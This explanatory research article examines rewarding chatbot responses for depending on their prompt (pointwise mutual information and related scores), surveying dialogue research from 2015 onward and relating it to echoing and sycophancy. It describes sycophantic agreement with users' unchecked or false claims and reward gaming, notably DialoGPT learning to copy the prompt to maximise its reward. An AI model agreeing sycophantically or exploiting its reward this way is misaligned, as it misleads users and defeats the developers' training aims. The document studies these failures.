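# Rewarding responses for depending on the prompt, and the risk of echoing and sycophancy

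## What does it mean to reward a response for depending on its prompt?

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and a chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to respond to people. Much of that further training uses a reward, which is a score for each response, to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most rewards reflect whether people like a response or whether it is correct. Some, called dependence rewards here, reflect how much the response depends on the user's message, and are high when the response is likely after that message and unlikely after others. Researchers first used dependence rewards to fix chatbots that gave everyone the same dull reply, and now use them again to train and personalise large language models without human labels.

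Suppose a home baker tells a chatbot, "My sourdough keeps coming out dense. I think I'm kneading it too much. What should I change?" The chatbot might reply, "Hard to say, a lot of things could be going on." This is a generic response, which would fit almost any prompt. It might instead reply, "Kneading by hand rarely does that. Dense sourdough usually hasn't risen for long enough, so giving the dough a few more hours somewhere warm should help." This is a specific response, which fits this prompt and few others. Or it might reply, "So your sourdough keeps coming out dense, you think you're kneading it too much, and you'd like to know what to change." This third reply depends on the baker's message about as much as a reply can, but it doesn't help the baker.

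Rewarding a response for depending on its prompt clearly discourages the generic reply. It is much less clear whether the reward favors the advice or the echo, or how it affects the way a response handles the baker's theory about kneading, which is also part of the message.

### The training set-up

The prompt, x, is everything the model receives before it responds, including the user's message and often earlier conversation, instructions or stored notes about the user. The response is y. The model being trained is called the policy because, for every prompt, it gives a probability distribution over possible responses, π(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x". The policy starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, which stays fixed so that developers can measure how far the policy has moved. The reward is a number, r(x, y). In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback,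 it comes from a separate reward model that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer.

Maximising the reward and nothing else tends to end badly, so the usual objective also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from the reference model's:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves some variety instead of letting the policy collapse onto a single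 high-scoring answer.

The same paper introduced a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, that does away with the separate reward model. Its data are triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The derivation starts from a known result: the policy that does best under the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

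Solving that for the reward gives r = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt, and comparisons are all the data contain. DPO therefore trains the policy directly, by minimising

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: relative to the reference model, widen the gap between the chosen response and the rejected one. Pairs on which the policy currently has the order badly wrong get the most weight. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that a person did the choosing, so any rule that sorts responses into better and worse can supply the pairs.

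### Putting a number on dependence

Prompt-response dependence is how much knowing the prompt changes the probability of the response. Measuring it takes a baseline, the marginal probability of the response, which is its probability averaged over all prompts:

p(y) = Σₓ p(x) · p(y|x)

Each prompt counts in proportion to how often it turns up. "I don't know" has a high marginal probability for a whole sentence, and the advice about letting sourdough rise has a tiny one. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of one prompt and one response is then

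PMI(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when the prompt makes the response more likely than usual, zero when the prompt makes no difference, and negative when the prompt makes the response less likely. Linguists use the same score to find word pairs, such as "Hong" and "Kong", that occur together far more often than chance would predict. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) applied it to chatbots that tended to answer "I don't know" whatever the input.

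Some made-up numbers show why it helps. Suppose "I don't know" has probability 0.02 both after the baker's message and on average over all messages, so its PMI is ln 1 = 0. The specific advice has probability 0.001 after the baker's message but only 0.00001 on average, so its PMI is ln 100, about 4.6. Plain likelihood, p(y|x), favors the generic reply by 20 to 1, but PMI favors the specific advice because the generic reply is no more likely after the baker's message than it is on average.

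The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how much of that reversal remains after training. If the reward is PMI, computed from the reference model's probabilities p, the best policy weights each response by its old probability times (p(y|x) / p(y)) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the generic reply keeps a weight of 0.02 while the advice rises to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the advice is five times as likely. With β = 2, the advice rises only to 0.01, and the generic reply is still twice as likely. A complete description of a method that trains on PMI therefore has to include β.

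PMI has a second form, which turns out to matter a great deal. The probability that a prompt and a response occur together factors in two ways:

p(y|x) · p(x) = p(x|y) · p(y)

Dividing both sides by p(x) · p(y) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, the amount that the prompt helps someone predict the response exactly equals the amount that the response helps someone who never saw the prompt work out what it was. Rewarding responses that the prompt makes more likely therefore also rewards responses that make the prompt easier to infer.

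Suppose one message in a million is the baker's question. A stranger who reads only "I don't know" still has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the question. Reading the advice about sourdough can raise that chance to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100, which gives the same ln 100 as before. The score also has a ceiling. Since p(x|y) can't exceed 1, PMI can't exceed −log p(x), which here is about 13.8, and a response reaches that ceiling only by identifying its prompt beyond doubt. Good advice often narrows down the question quite well as a side effect, while repeating the question does so by construction. Neither form of the equation measures whether the response is true.

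PMI scores one prompt with one response. Mutual information is the average of PMI over all prompts and responses, weighted by how often each pair occurs:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · PMI(x, y)

The average score is never negative, though individual scores can be. It is zero only when the responses don't depend on the prompts, as with a chatbot that picks replies at random from the same list whatever the user types.

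Often the interesting part of the input is the part about the user. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, give the example of the request "Explain random variables", which might come from someone with a doctorate in mathematics or from a seventh-grader who has just met probability. Call the information about the user c. The dependence of the response on c, with the request held fixed, is

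log p(y|x, c) − log p(y|x)

and its average is the conditional mutual information, I(Y; C|X). Here the baseline is the response's probability after the same request from users in general. An explanation that would suit anybody scores near zero, however accurate it is, and an explanation that fits the seventh-grader and few others scores high. That makes conditional mutual information a natural reward for personalisation, which means adapting a response to what is known about the particular user. But c can hold more than a reading level. It can hold the user's politics, or a conviction that the trouble with the bread is the kneading, and the formula treats all of it alike.

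### Echoing, mirroring, agreement and flattery

People who complain that a chatbot "just tells you what you want to hear" may have any of several behaviours in mind. They come apart on the baker's question:

| Behaviour | What the response does | A reply to the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing | Repeats the prompt's wording or content in place of answering | "Your sourdough is dense and you suspect the kneading." |
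| Mirroring | Adopts the user's framing, viewpoint or manner, not necessarily their words | Five tips for gentler kneading, with no mention of any other cause |
| Agreement | Endorses the user's claim | "Yes, too much kneading is the problem." |
| Flattery | Offers praise or warmth that could go with any prompt | "What a great question! You have wonderful instincts." |

A single reply can do several of these at once, but each can occur without the others. The echo in the table contains no opinion on kneading. The five tips don't include the claim that kneading is the cause, but a baker who reads them will conclude that it is.

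*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference between adopting a view and endorsing it to separate two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy covers overly agreeable or flattering responses, while perspective sycophancy covers responses that reflect the user's viewpoint too much. In the paper's example of the second kind, a model describes a news article through a liberal or conservative lens to match the reader, without saying that the reader is right. The paper concedes that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive is a normative question. Someone who asks for a summary in plain words, or for help writing an email in their own style, wants the response to mirror them.

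Research on human communication, which *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reviews, treats flattery as overt and excessive praise, usually with a purpose, and distinguishes it from subtler ingratiation such as conspicuous agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products, and counts as excessive only the part that exceeds what the occasion warrants. The warranted amount rises with the quality of the contribution and falls with the ability expected of the person, so "well done" for working out 5 + 5 is fine for a small child and odd for a professor of mathematics. The paper also points out that a model can disagree with someone while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them. This distinction matters for a dependence reward because "What a great question!" is about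 as likely after one prompt as after another, so its PMI is close to zero, whereas agreement with a particular claim can only follow a prompt that contains the claim.

### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user where the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Researchers disagree about when a situation calls for these. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Individual ratings varied considerably, but on average the researchers judged siding with a user's position to be sycophantic whether the model did it openly (1.13) or through framing and omission (1.20). Subtle accommodation of the user as a person, which includes copying their communication style, averaged 0.14, close to neutral.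 Copying a user's viewpoint and copying their style both make a response depend on its prompt, but the researchers judged them very differently. The survey also scored agreement with factually accurate beliefs as the opposite of sycophancy.

Agreeing with a user is not always sycophantic, since users are often correct. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) account for this in their labels by comparing the user's claim, the model's response and the true answer. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user believes it is 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine. They count a case only if the model reliably gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question, because otherwise the model might answer 5 out of ignorance.

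Outside arithmetic, the user may know something that the model doesn't. Suppose the baker adds that the dough spends half an hour in a stand mixer at top speed. Over-kneading is then a serious possibility, so moving towards the baker's theory improves the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) generalise this. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they treat a user's claim as evidence, sometimes weak, and the model's error as giving it more weight than its support justifies. They judge that support as it stood when the model responded, not by how the answer turned out. This can reverse a label based only on the true answer. A model that accepts a well-sourced claim has done nothing wrong if the claim later proves false. But if a model drops a well-founded answer for a user's lucky guess, it has deferred too much, even though it ends up correct. This standard seems better in principle,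 but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide how much weight a bare assertion deserves.

Sycophancy doesn't need a false statement either. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, which includes factual grounding, scrutiny of premises and suitable caveats. Politeness, warmth and an adapted style don't meet the rule by themselves. The five kneading tips could well meet it, even if every tip is sound, because they build on a premise that nobody checked. So measuring sycophancy fairly requires checking whether the user's view was valid, as well as whether the model moved towards it.

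PMI measures only how much the prompt changes the probability of a response. Does rewarding a model for making its responses depend on the prompt also teach it to repeat its users' words, adopt their framing and agree with their opinions when it shouldn't? And when models do behave this way, is the cause the reward for dependence or a reward for whatever people approve of?

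## Why did dialogue researchers reward dependence, and what did it gain?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA carried on conversations by looking for keywords in each message and turning the user's words into a reply. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation on chatbots, recounts that when ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or copied a sentence from earlier in the conversation. Fifty years later researchers had replaced the hand-written rules with neural networks that learned from millions of real exchanges, and these networks also produced stock phrases, though nobody had programmed them to.

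The networks of that period were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one part reads the message and another writes the reply a word at a time. Training adjusts both parts to raise p(y|x) for the replies that people actually gave. In 2015 Li and colleagues trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its most probable reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", followed by "I'm fine", with "Twenty-five" much further down the list. When it was asked for its name, the most probable reply was also "I don't know", ahead of "My name is Robert". Four stock lines, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of everything the standard model generated on the film data.

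### Why likelihood produced safe replies

Part of the cause is that "I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the sentences in those subtitles, which is a lot for a single phrase in such a varied collection. But few people say it when asked their age, so frequency can't be the only cause.

Suppose 95 of every 100 people asked their age give one, spread evenly over 50 ages, and the other five say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1.9%, and "I don't know" has 5%. A program that always picks the most probable sentence will answer "I don't know", even though most people would give an age. The model's probabilities could be accurate in this case, and the fault would lie in always picking the most probable sentence.

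*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) grouped the existing explanations for dull replies into three and added a fourth. Some researchers thought the models had too little variability, so they fed a random number into each reply. Jiang and de Rijke objected that this adds variety through randomness but leaves the underlying model as dull as before. Others thought the message had too little influence on the part of the network that writes the reply, so they gave that part more ways to attend to the message. The third explanation, from Li and colleagues, blamed the objective. Jiang and de Rijke added over-confidence. In the replies they plotted, the model's probability for its favourite next word kept rising as the sentence went on, so a reply that began blandly tended to stay bland. They suggested penalising confident predictions, which nobody had yet tried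 on this problem, and expected each of the four explanations to account for part of it.

How a chatbot chooses its reply also matters, as the 2015 experiments hinted. The usual method, beam search, keeps many promising partial sentences at each step (200 in this case) and so comes close to finding the most probable reply. A cruder search that kept only one partial sentence produced replies that were more varied and more like human ones, apparently because it missed the most probable reply more often. Li and colleagues argued for finding the right objective and optimising it properly rather than adding noise to the wrong one.

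Google's results five years later favour random sampling. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a much larger model trained by plain maximum likelihood on 40 billion words of social media. Its replies were still tedious with beam search. Of its ten best answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", seven were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love it" and the other three were "Why don't you like the ocean?" But when the researchers drew 20 replies at random and kept the most probable of those, Meena talked about snorkelling and moving to Hawaii. Versions of the model that predicted text better also gave more specific replies (R² = 0.94). A strong enough model with a different way of choosing replies could therefore be specific without a reward for dependence. Nobody had a model that strong in 2015, so it was reasonable to try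 changing the objective.

### The two scores of 2015

Li and colleagues left training alone and changed the score by which the finished model chose its reply. Their first version subtracts some of the reply's general popularity:

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

The constant λ sets how much popularity counts against a reply. At λ = 0 the score is plain likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is PMI. With the earlier made-up numbers for the sourdough question, the advice scores higher than the generic reply once λ exceeds about 0.39.

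Subtracting log p(y) also rewards bad grammar, because p(y) is high for fluent sentences as well as dull ones. Ungrammatical replies did get through in practice, although in theory a λ below 1 should prevent this. A garbled sentence should lose more from the first term than it gains from the second, but the difference can be small. If the sentence is equally unlikely whatever the prompt, its score is (1 − λ) log p(y), so λ = 0.9 removes nine-tenths of the penalty for being garbled. A small error in the model's estimate of p(y|x) can then be enough for the garbled sentence to outscore a fluent one.

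The fix was to subtract popularity only for the first few words of the reply. Discouraging a stock phrase helps most there because those words largely determine what follows, and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later. The score could then guide the search directly, word by word.

The second version uses Bayes' rule to replace p(y), which gives

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so can't affect which reply wins. Here λ moves between two quite different questions. At λ = 0 the best reply is the one that the message makes most probable. At λ = 1 it is the one from which a reader could best guess the message, and nothing else counts. To estimate p(x|y), the researchers trained a second network on the same conversations with messages and replies swapped.

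This two-way score can't guide the search, because p(x|y) can't be computed until the reply is complete. The chatbot therefore generates a long list of candidates by ordinary likelihood and re-ranks them with the two-way score. The candidates are mostly grammatical, which solves the problem with the first score, but re-ranking can only choose from that list, so if every candidate is dull, the reply will be too.

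The researchers trained on 23 million Twitter conversations and tested both scores on 2,114. They also tested the scores on about 2,000 exchanges from film scripts. They used two automatic measures, BLEU and distinct-2. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a chatbot's reply shares with replies people gave. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of words, so it falls when a chatbot repeats itself.

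| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Film BLEU | Film distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.0136 |
| First score (subtract popularity) | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.0660 |
| Two-way score | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.0303 |

Both scores helped on both datasets. On Twitter, the two-way score raised BLEU by 21% and more than doubled variety. On film dialogue, it raised BLEU by only 12.5% (the paper prints 28.2%, which doesn't match its own figures), and the first score did much better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the candidate lists, which were so conservative on film dialogue that re-ranking had few varied replies to choose from.

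People also slightly preferred the new replies. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, and the two-way score beat plain likelihood by an average of 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.14. But the judges had been told to prefer the more specific reply. The Twitter test set also favored specific replies, since its compilers had selected partly for interesting ones. In a separate set of ratings, judges without that instruction gave the two-way score's replies 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but nobody rated the plain model's replies on the same scale. The 2015 paper is therefore convincing evidence that the scores made replies more specific, but much weaker evidence that people liked them better when they hadn't been told to look for specificity.

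The judges didn't favor responses for variety alone. An older system built on machine translation used more varied wording than any of the neural models, with a distinct-2 of 0.351, but the judges preferred the two-way score's responses by a margin of 0.29.

### From choosing replies to training on the reward

A better choice of single replies didn't make for good conversations. When researchers let two copies of the 2015 system talk to each other, they soon got stuck exchanging "See you later". Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this by training on simulated conversations, with a reward for each turn made up of three parts:

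- Ease of answering, with a weight of 0.25, is high when the turn is unlikely to draw one of eight dull replies such as "I have no idea".
- Information flow, also 0.25, is high when the turn differs in meaning from the same speaker's previous turn.
- Semantic coherence, with a weight of 0.5, adds log p(y|x) and log p(x|y), each divided by length.

The third part is essentially the two-way score with equal weights. In 2015 that score was used to prevent dull replies. In 2016 the first part of the reward largely served that purpose, and mutual information was used to keep the model from earning reward with ungrammatical or irrelevant replies. It now accounted for half of the reward. The second part discouraged a speaker from repeating itself, but no part discouraged repeating the other speaker.

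The researchers started from an ordinary likelihood model, trained it on the mutual information reward alone, and then let two copies converse, at first for two turns and eventually for five. On 1,000 opening messages, the plain model kept a conversation going for 2.68 turns on average, the mutual information model for 3.40 and the full system for 4.48. The proportion of distinct two-word sequences also rose, from 0.015 to 0.031 to 0.041. The conversation lengths overstate the full system's advantage, because a conversation was counted as over when a speaker gave a dull reply or largely repeated itself, which are nearly the same things the reward penalised.

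Human judges compared the full system with the mutual information model. The two were close on single replies, where the full system won 40% of comparisons and lost 36%. On whole five-turn conversations, it won 72% and lost 12%. Since both systems used mutual information, these results are evidence for the other parts of the reward and for training on whole conversations. The evidence for mutual information itself comes only from the automatic measures. Li, Monroe and colleagues acknowledged that no hand-written formula could capture a good conversation, and thought the rewards would ideally come from people.

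Two years later, in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) distinguished informativeness from diversity, which the earlier work had treated as one property. A chatbot that alternates between "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse without being informative. One that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz" is informative but lacks diversity. The researchers wanted a separate training signal for each property.

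For diversity they used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real replies from generated ones while the chatbot learns to fool it. For informativeness they used mutual information, which is too expensive to compute exactly because it requires the true p(x|y). They trained a network q to guess the message from the reply, and relied on the identity

I(X; Y) = H(X) + average KL(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y)) + average log q(x|y)

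H(X) measures how varied the messages are, and the KL term measures how far q's guesses are from the right ones. Neither can be negative, so the last term can never exceed the mutual information, and raising it raises a guaranteed minimum. In plain words, the chatbot earns more when another network, seeing only its reply, can work out what the user wrote. The second reading of PMI, which in 2015 was a way to choose among finished sentences, had become something to train on. (The developers of DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot, tried to train on a similar reward and got a model that copied its prompt.)

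The paper includes a version with the adversarial training but without the mutual information term, which shows what that term added. On 2,000 Reddit messages, the term raised BLEU from 1.83 to 2.04 and hardly changed distinct-2 (0.199 to 0.205). On Twitter, it raised BLEU from 0.62 to 0.85 but lowered distinct-2 from 0.102 to 0.092. These results are rather different from those of 2015. With adversarial training already providing variety, rewarding dependence mainly brought replies closer to what people had said. The replies still didn't always make sense. When asked why someone would throw a lighter, the model with the added term replied, "Though he didn't use a potato."

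Human judges saw a smaller improvement than the automatic measures suggest. Seven people compared each pair of replies to 600 messages. A version that also trained the guessing network adversarially received 51.6% of preferences for informativeness and 49.7% for relevance against a re-implementation of the 2015 method. The simpler version was indistinguishable from the 2015 method on both. Human replies beat the best version by 61.5% to 38.5% on informativeness, so the remaining gap was much larger than the improvement from the new objective.

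### Do people want specific replies?

All of this work assumed that more specific replies are better. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested that assumption using a chatbot with adjustable controls. One control raised or lowered the probability of rare words, as a stand-in for specificity. Another did the same for words close in meaning to what the other person had just said. These controls aren't the same as PMI, but they separate two things that PMI combines. Rare words make a reply less likely in general, and related words make the prompt easier to guess.

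More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns and then answered questions about the conversation. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 4, before adjusting for harsh and lenient raters. A weight of 0 means the control is off.

| Control | Weight | Measured level | Engaging | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (human level 0.21) | −10 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 3.33 |
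| | 0 | 0.18 | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| | 4 | 0.21 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| | 6 | 0.25 | 2.96 | 3.50 |
| | 8 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Relatedness (human level 0.17) | −10 | −0.09 | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| | 0 | 0.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |
| | 5 | 0.44 | 2.88 | 3.49 |
| | 10 | 0.67 | 2.39 | 3.16 |
| | 13 | 0.73 | 2.10 | 2.70 |

Of the versions with this specificity control, the most engaging had a weight of 4, and its words were about as rare as those in human replies. At a weight of 8, the chatbot scored no better than the most generic version, mostly because it had stopped making sense. Interest kept rising past 4. In direct comparisons with the version at 0, people found the chatbot more interesting 75.5% of the time at a weight of 4 and 84.1% at 6, although its replies made less sense at 6.

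Increasing relatedness never helped. This surprised See and colleagues, who had looked through 100 examples and concluded that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, whereas the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. See and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than they themselves did, and generic, unrelated ones less. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that the uncontrolled chatbot was already close to the human level of relatedness, and the smallest increase anyone tried took it to more than two and a half times that level. The experiment shows that people dislike replies with far more relatedness than a human's, but it didn't test whether they would like slightly more.

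Turning up relatedness also made the chatbot parrot the user's last message. To stop this, the researchers had to forbid it from reusing any two-word sequence the user had written. They later found that this ban, combined with a similar one on repetition within a reply, made the chatbot more engaging even with the relatedness control off (3.01 against 2.89).

Google's developers measured specificity more directly, by asking people to label it. For Meena in 2020, crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. To show why both measures were necessary, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Its replies made sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, but were never specific. Meena averaged 79% over the two measures in free conversation,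 compared with 86% for people. People made sense in 97% of their turns but were specific in only 75%, so a chatbot that is specific every time doesn't talk as people do.

By 2022 it had become too easy for a chatbot's reply to be specific without being useful. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Google's next chatbot, gives the example of a user asking how to throw a ball. The reply "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" makes sense and is specific to the question, but it is useless to anyone who needed to ask. The researchers therefore added a third label, interestingness, for replies that were insightful, witty or likely to catch someone's attention. When LaMDA ranked its candidate replies, making sense counted three times as much as either specificity or interestingness, so specificity, which had previously been the objective,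 made up only a fifth of the total weight.

The social dialogue experiment in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) provides similar evidence. Hardy, Paranjape and colleagues had people chat with several language models. Users found OpenAI's Davinci the most specific to what they had said, but rated the related model TextDavinci higher on fluency, making sense, humanness, interest and overall quality. Even so, they were about as willing to keep talking to Davinci as to TextDavinci. Specificity may have made up for some of Davinci's faults, though the two models differed in too many ways to be sure.

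### Nobody measured agreement

In both Google papers, the example of a specific reply agrees with the speaker. If someone says "I love tennis", Adiwardana and colleagues count "That's nice" as generic and "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" as specific. For "I love Eurovision", Thoppilan and colleagues give "Me too" a zero for specificity and "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" a one, because it repeats the speaker's words. But a reply didn't have to agree to count as specific. When Meena answered "You must have read a lot of books" with "Reading's for nerds", the raters marked the reply both sensible and specific.

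The earlier papers contain similar examples. One of the film lines in the 2015 paper accuses a man of being behind a scheme to crash a computer network. The plain model replied that it didn't know what the speaker was talking about. With the first of the two new scores, it replied, "Yes, he is, isn't he?" We can't tell from one example how often this happened, but it shows that a chatbot can become less generic just by taking the speaker's word for something. Li, Monroe and colleagues compared their aim of keeping a conversation going to "Yes, and", the rule in improvised comedy that a performer should accept whatever a partner has just made up and build on it. That works on stage, but it is poor advice when the partner has the facts wrong.

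None of the measures could have detected this. BLEU hardly distinguishes "I love tennis" from "I don't love tennis", because most of the words are the same. See and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot paid attention to what they said, which it can do whether it agrees or disagrees. Zhang and colleagues noted that a bare "Yes" is relevant but not very informative, but did not pursue the point. Meena's raters had instructions to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, so agreeing with a false claim could have lowered its score. But the fixed test conversations were mostly small talk about tastes, hobbies and feelings, where there is seldom a fact to get wrong.

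None of these studies compared replies that agree with the user to replies that disagree, or counted whether agreement became more common than disagreement as the reward for dependence went up. The experiment would have been simple, since both kinds of reply can be specific to the prompt. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" and "It bores me, even when Federer is playing" are both specific replies to "I love tennis".

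## When does the reward teach a model to repeat the prompt?

Microsoft researchers made the chatbot DialoGPT by training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. *DIALOGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments with the same score for how much a reply depends on the prompt. Using the score to choose among finished replies made the chatbot less bland, and it copied its prompt only when it was trained on the score.

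The score was p(x|y), the probability that a second, "backward" model assigned to the user's message given only the reply. The researchers randomly sampled 16 replies from the chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with a greedy search, which takes the most probable word at every step, this raised the share of two-word sequences that were distinct from 26% to 46%. Judges who compared replies to 2,000 messages found the re-ranked reply more informative 54% of the time and less informative 41% of the time. They also rated it slightly above replies from real people (50% to 46%), perhaps because Reddit users' replies are often erratic or full of in-jokes. Some of the gain in variety may come from the random sampling, which also helped Meena, rather than from the score.

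The researchers then trained the chatbot to increase the score using policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a reply more likely when it scores above the average for its message. The score rose steadily, even on conversations not used in training, but the chatbot soon settled into repeating the user's message. The paper reports this result in a single paragraph, with no figures.

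Older networks hadn't done this, so the researchers guessed that the cause was the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly every language model since. They suggested that transformers are powerful enough to get trapped in a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They left regularised training, which would limit how the model changes, to later work.

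DialoGPT differed from the 2018 chatbot in its training as well as its architecture. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a similar reward in 2018, they gave it a weight of only 0.1 beside the adversarial objective, and added a little ordinary likelihood training. The adversarial objective uses a second network that learns to spot machine-written replies. That network should soon learn to spot copies too, which would discourage copying. The 2018 chatbot also compressed each message into 100 numbers before replying, whereas a transformer can look back at every word, which makes copying far easier. The DialoGPT result doesn't show which of these differences explains the copying.

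### Why a copy scores so well

It is also misleading to call the chatbot's copying a "local optimum", because no other reply can score higher than a copy of the prompt. The highest possible value of log p(x|y) is 0. A reply that fits 100 equally likely prompts scores ln(1/100), about −4.6, and one that fits ten scores about −2.3. A copy fits only one prompt, so it scores 0 or very close to it.

Good answers usually don't reveal the whole prompt. When someone asked DialoGPT for the first president of the United States, it answered "George Washington", which is correct but would also answer a question about who commanded the Continental Army. When someone asked which animal has black and white stripes, it answered, "A black and white striped cat." That answer is wrong, but it reveals more of the question than "A zebra" would.

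A chatbot could in principle reach the maximum reward without copying, by using any private code that gave each prompt its own reply, provided that the backward model could decode it. But the backward model was trained on human conversations, where private codes don't occur and a repeated sentence often points to its original, so it can already infer a prompt from a reply that copies it.

The forward version of the score, log p(y|x) − log p(y), has the same weakness. If the prompt is a fairly long question, a copy of it might have a log-probability of −5 given the prompt, because only the decision to start copying is unlikely, and after a few words the rest is easy to predict. Without the prompt, the copy is as improbable as any other long, specific sentence, say −90. A good answer might have −60 with the prompt and −90 without it, so the copy would score 85 and the good answer 30.

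| Response | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the prompt | −5 | −90 | 85 |
| Good answer | −60 | −90 | 30 |

(These scores are far above the earlier ceiling of 13.8 because the exact wording of a long message is much rarer than one in a million.)

The two responses are equally surprising to someone who hasn't seen the prompt. The user has seen it, so the copy hardly surprises them and can tell them almost nothing. The good answer is still surprising to the user, and PMI subtracts that remaining surprise, so the good answer scores lower than the copy. A reply has to be surprising to inform anyone, though surprise isn't valuable in itself, since gibberish is surprising too.

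### What keeps a model from copying

Both DialoGPT experiments used the same score, but only the one that trained the model on it produced a chatbot that repeats its prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a list yields a copy of the prompt only when the list contains one. With the made-up numbers above, the model copies its prompt about once in 150 attempts, so a list of 16 replies contains a copy about a tenth of the time. During training, every copy that turns up scores far above the average and becomes more probable, so more copies turn up next time.

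A KL penalty can stop this if it is strong enough. Any one good answer is very improbable, but there are a great many of them, so suppose that together they make up nearly all of the reference model's responses. The best policy under the penalised objective then produces copies and good answers in the ratio

exp(55/β − 5) to 1

The 55 is the copy's advantage in PMI, and the −5 reflects how rarely the reference model copies. With β = 1, the policy almost always copies. At β = 11, copies and other responses are equally common, and even at β = 20 about one response in ten is a copy.

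The result changes completely if the reference model hardly ever copies. Suppose a copy has a log-probability of −50 given the prompt instead of −5. Its PMI is then 40, still higher than the good answer's 30, but with β = 1 copies remain vanishingly rare. A mild penalty is therefore enough for a model with no habit of copying, while a model that copies even occasionally needs a much stronger one. This matters more than whether the developers use the forward or the backward form of the score. (Nam and colleagues keep a KL penalty and compute PMI from the fixed reference model, because they expect a reward based on the policy's own changing probabilities to be easier to exploit.)

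### Six metrics used as rewards

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tried much the same thing on a larger scale, though their aim was to test ways of grading chatbots rather than to build a better one. A trained metric is a model that reads a conversation and a reply and produces a score, in place of a human judge. They used each of six trained metrics as the reward for Blenderbot, a chatbot from Facebook, on three collections of conversations. The training objective they describe includes the metric's score but no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. They ran each of the 18 combinations ten times and analysed only the highest-scoring run, so their results show how badly each metric can fail but not how often.

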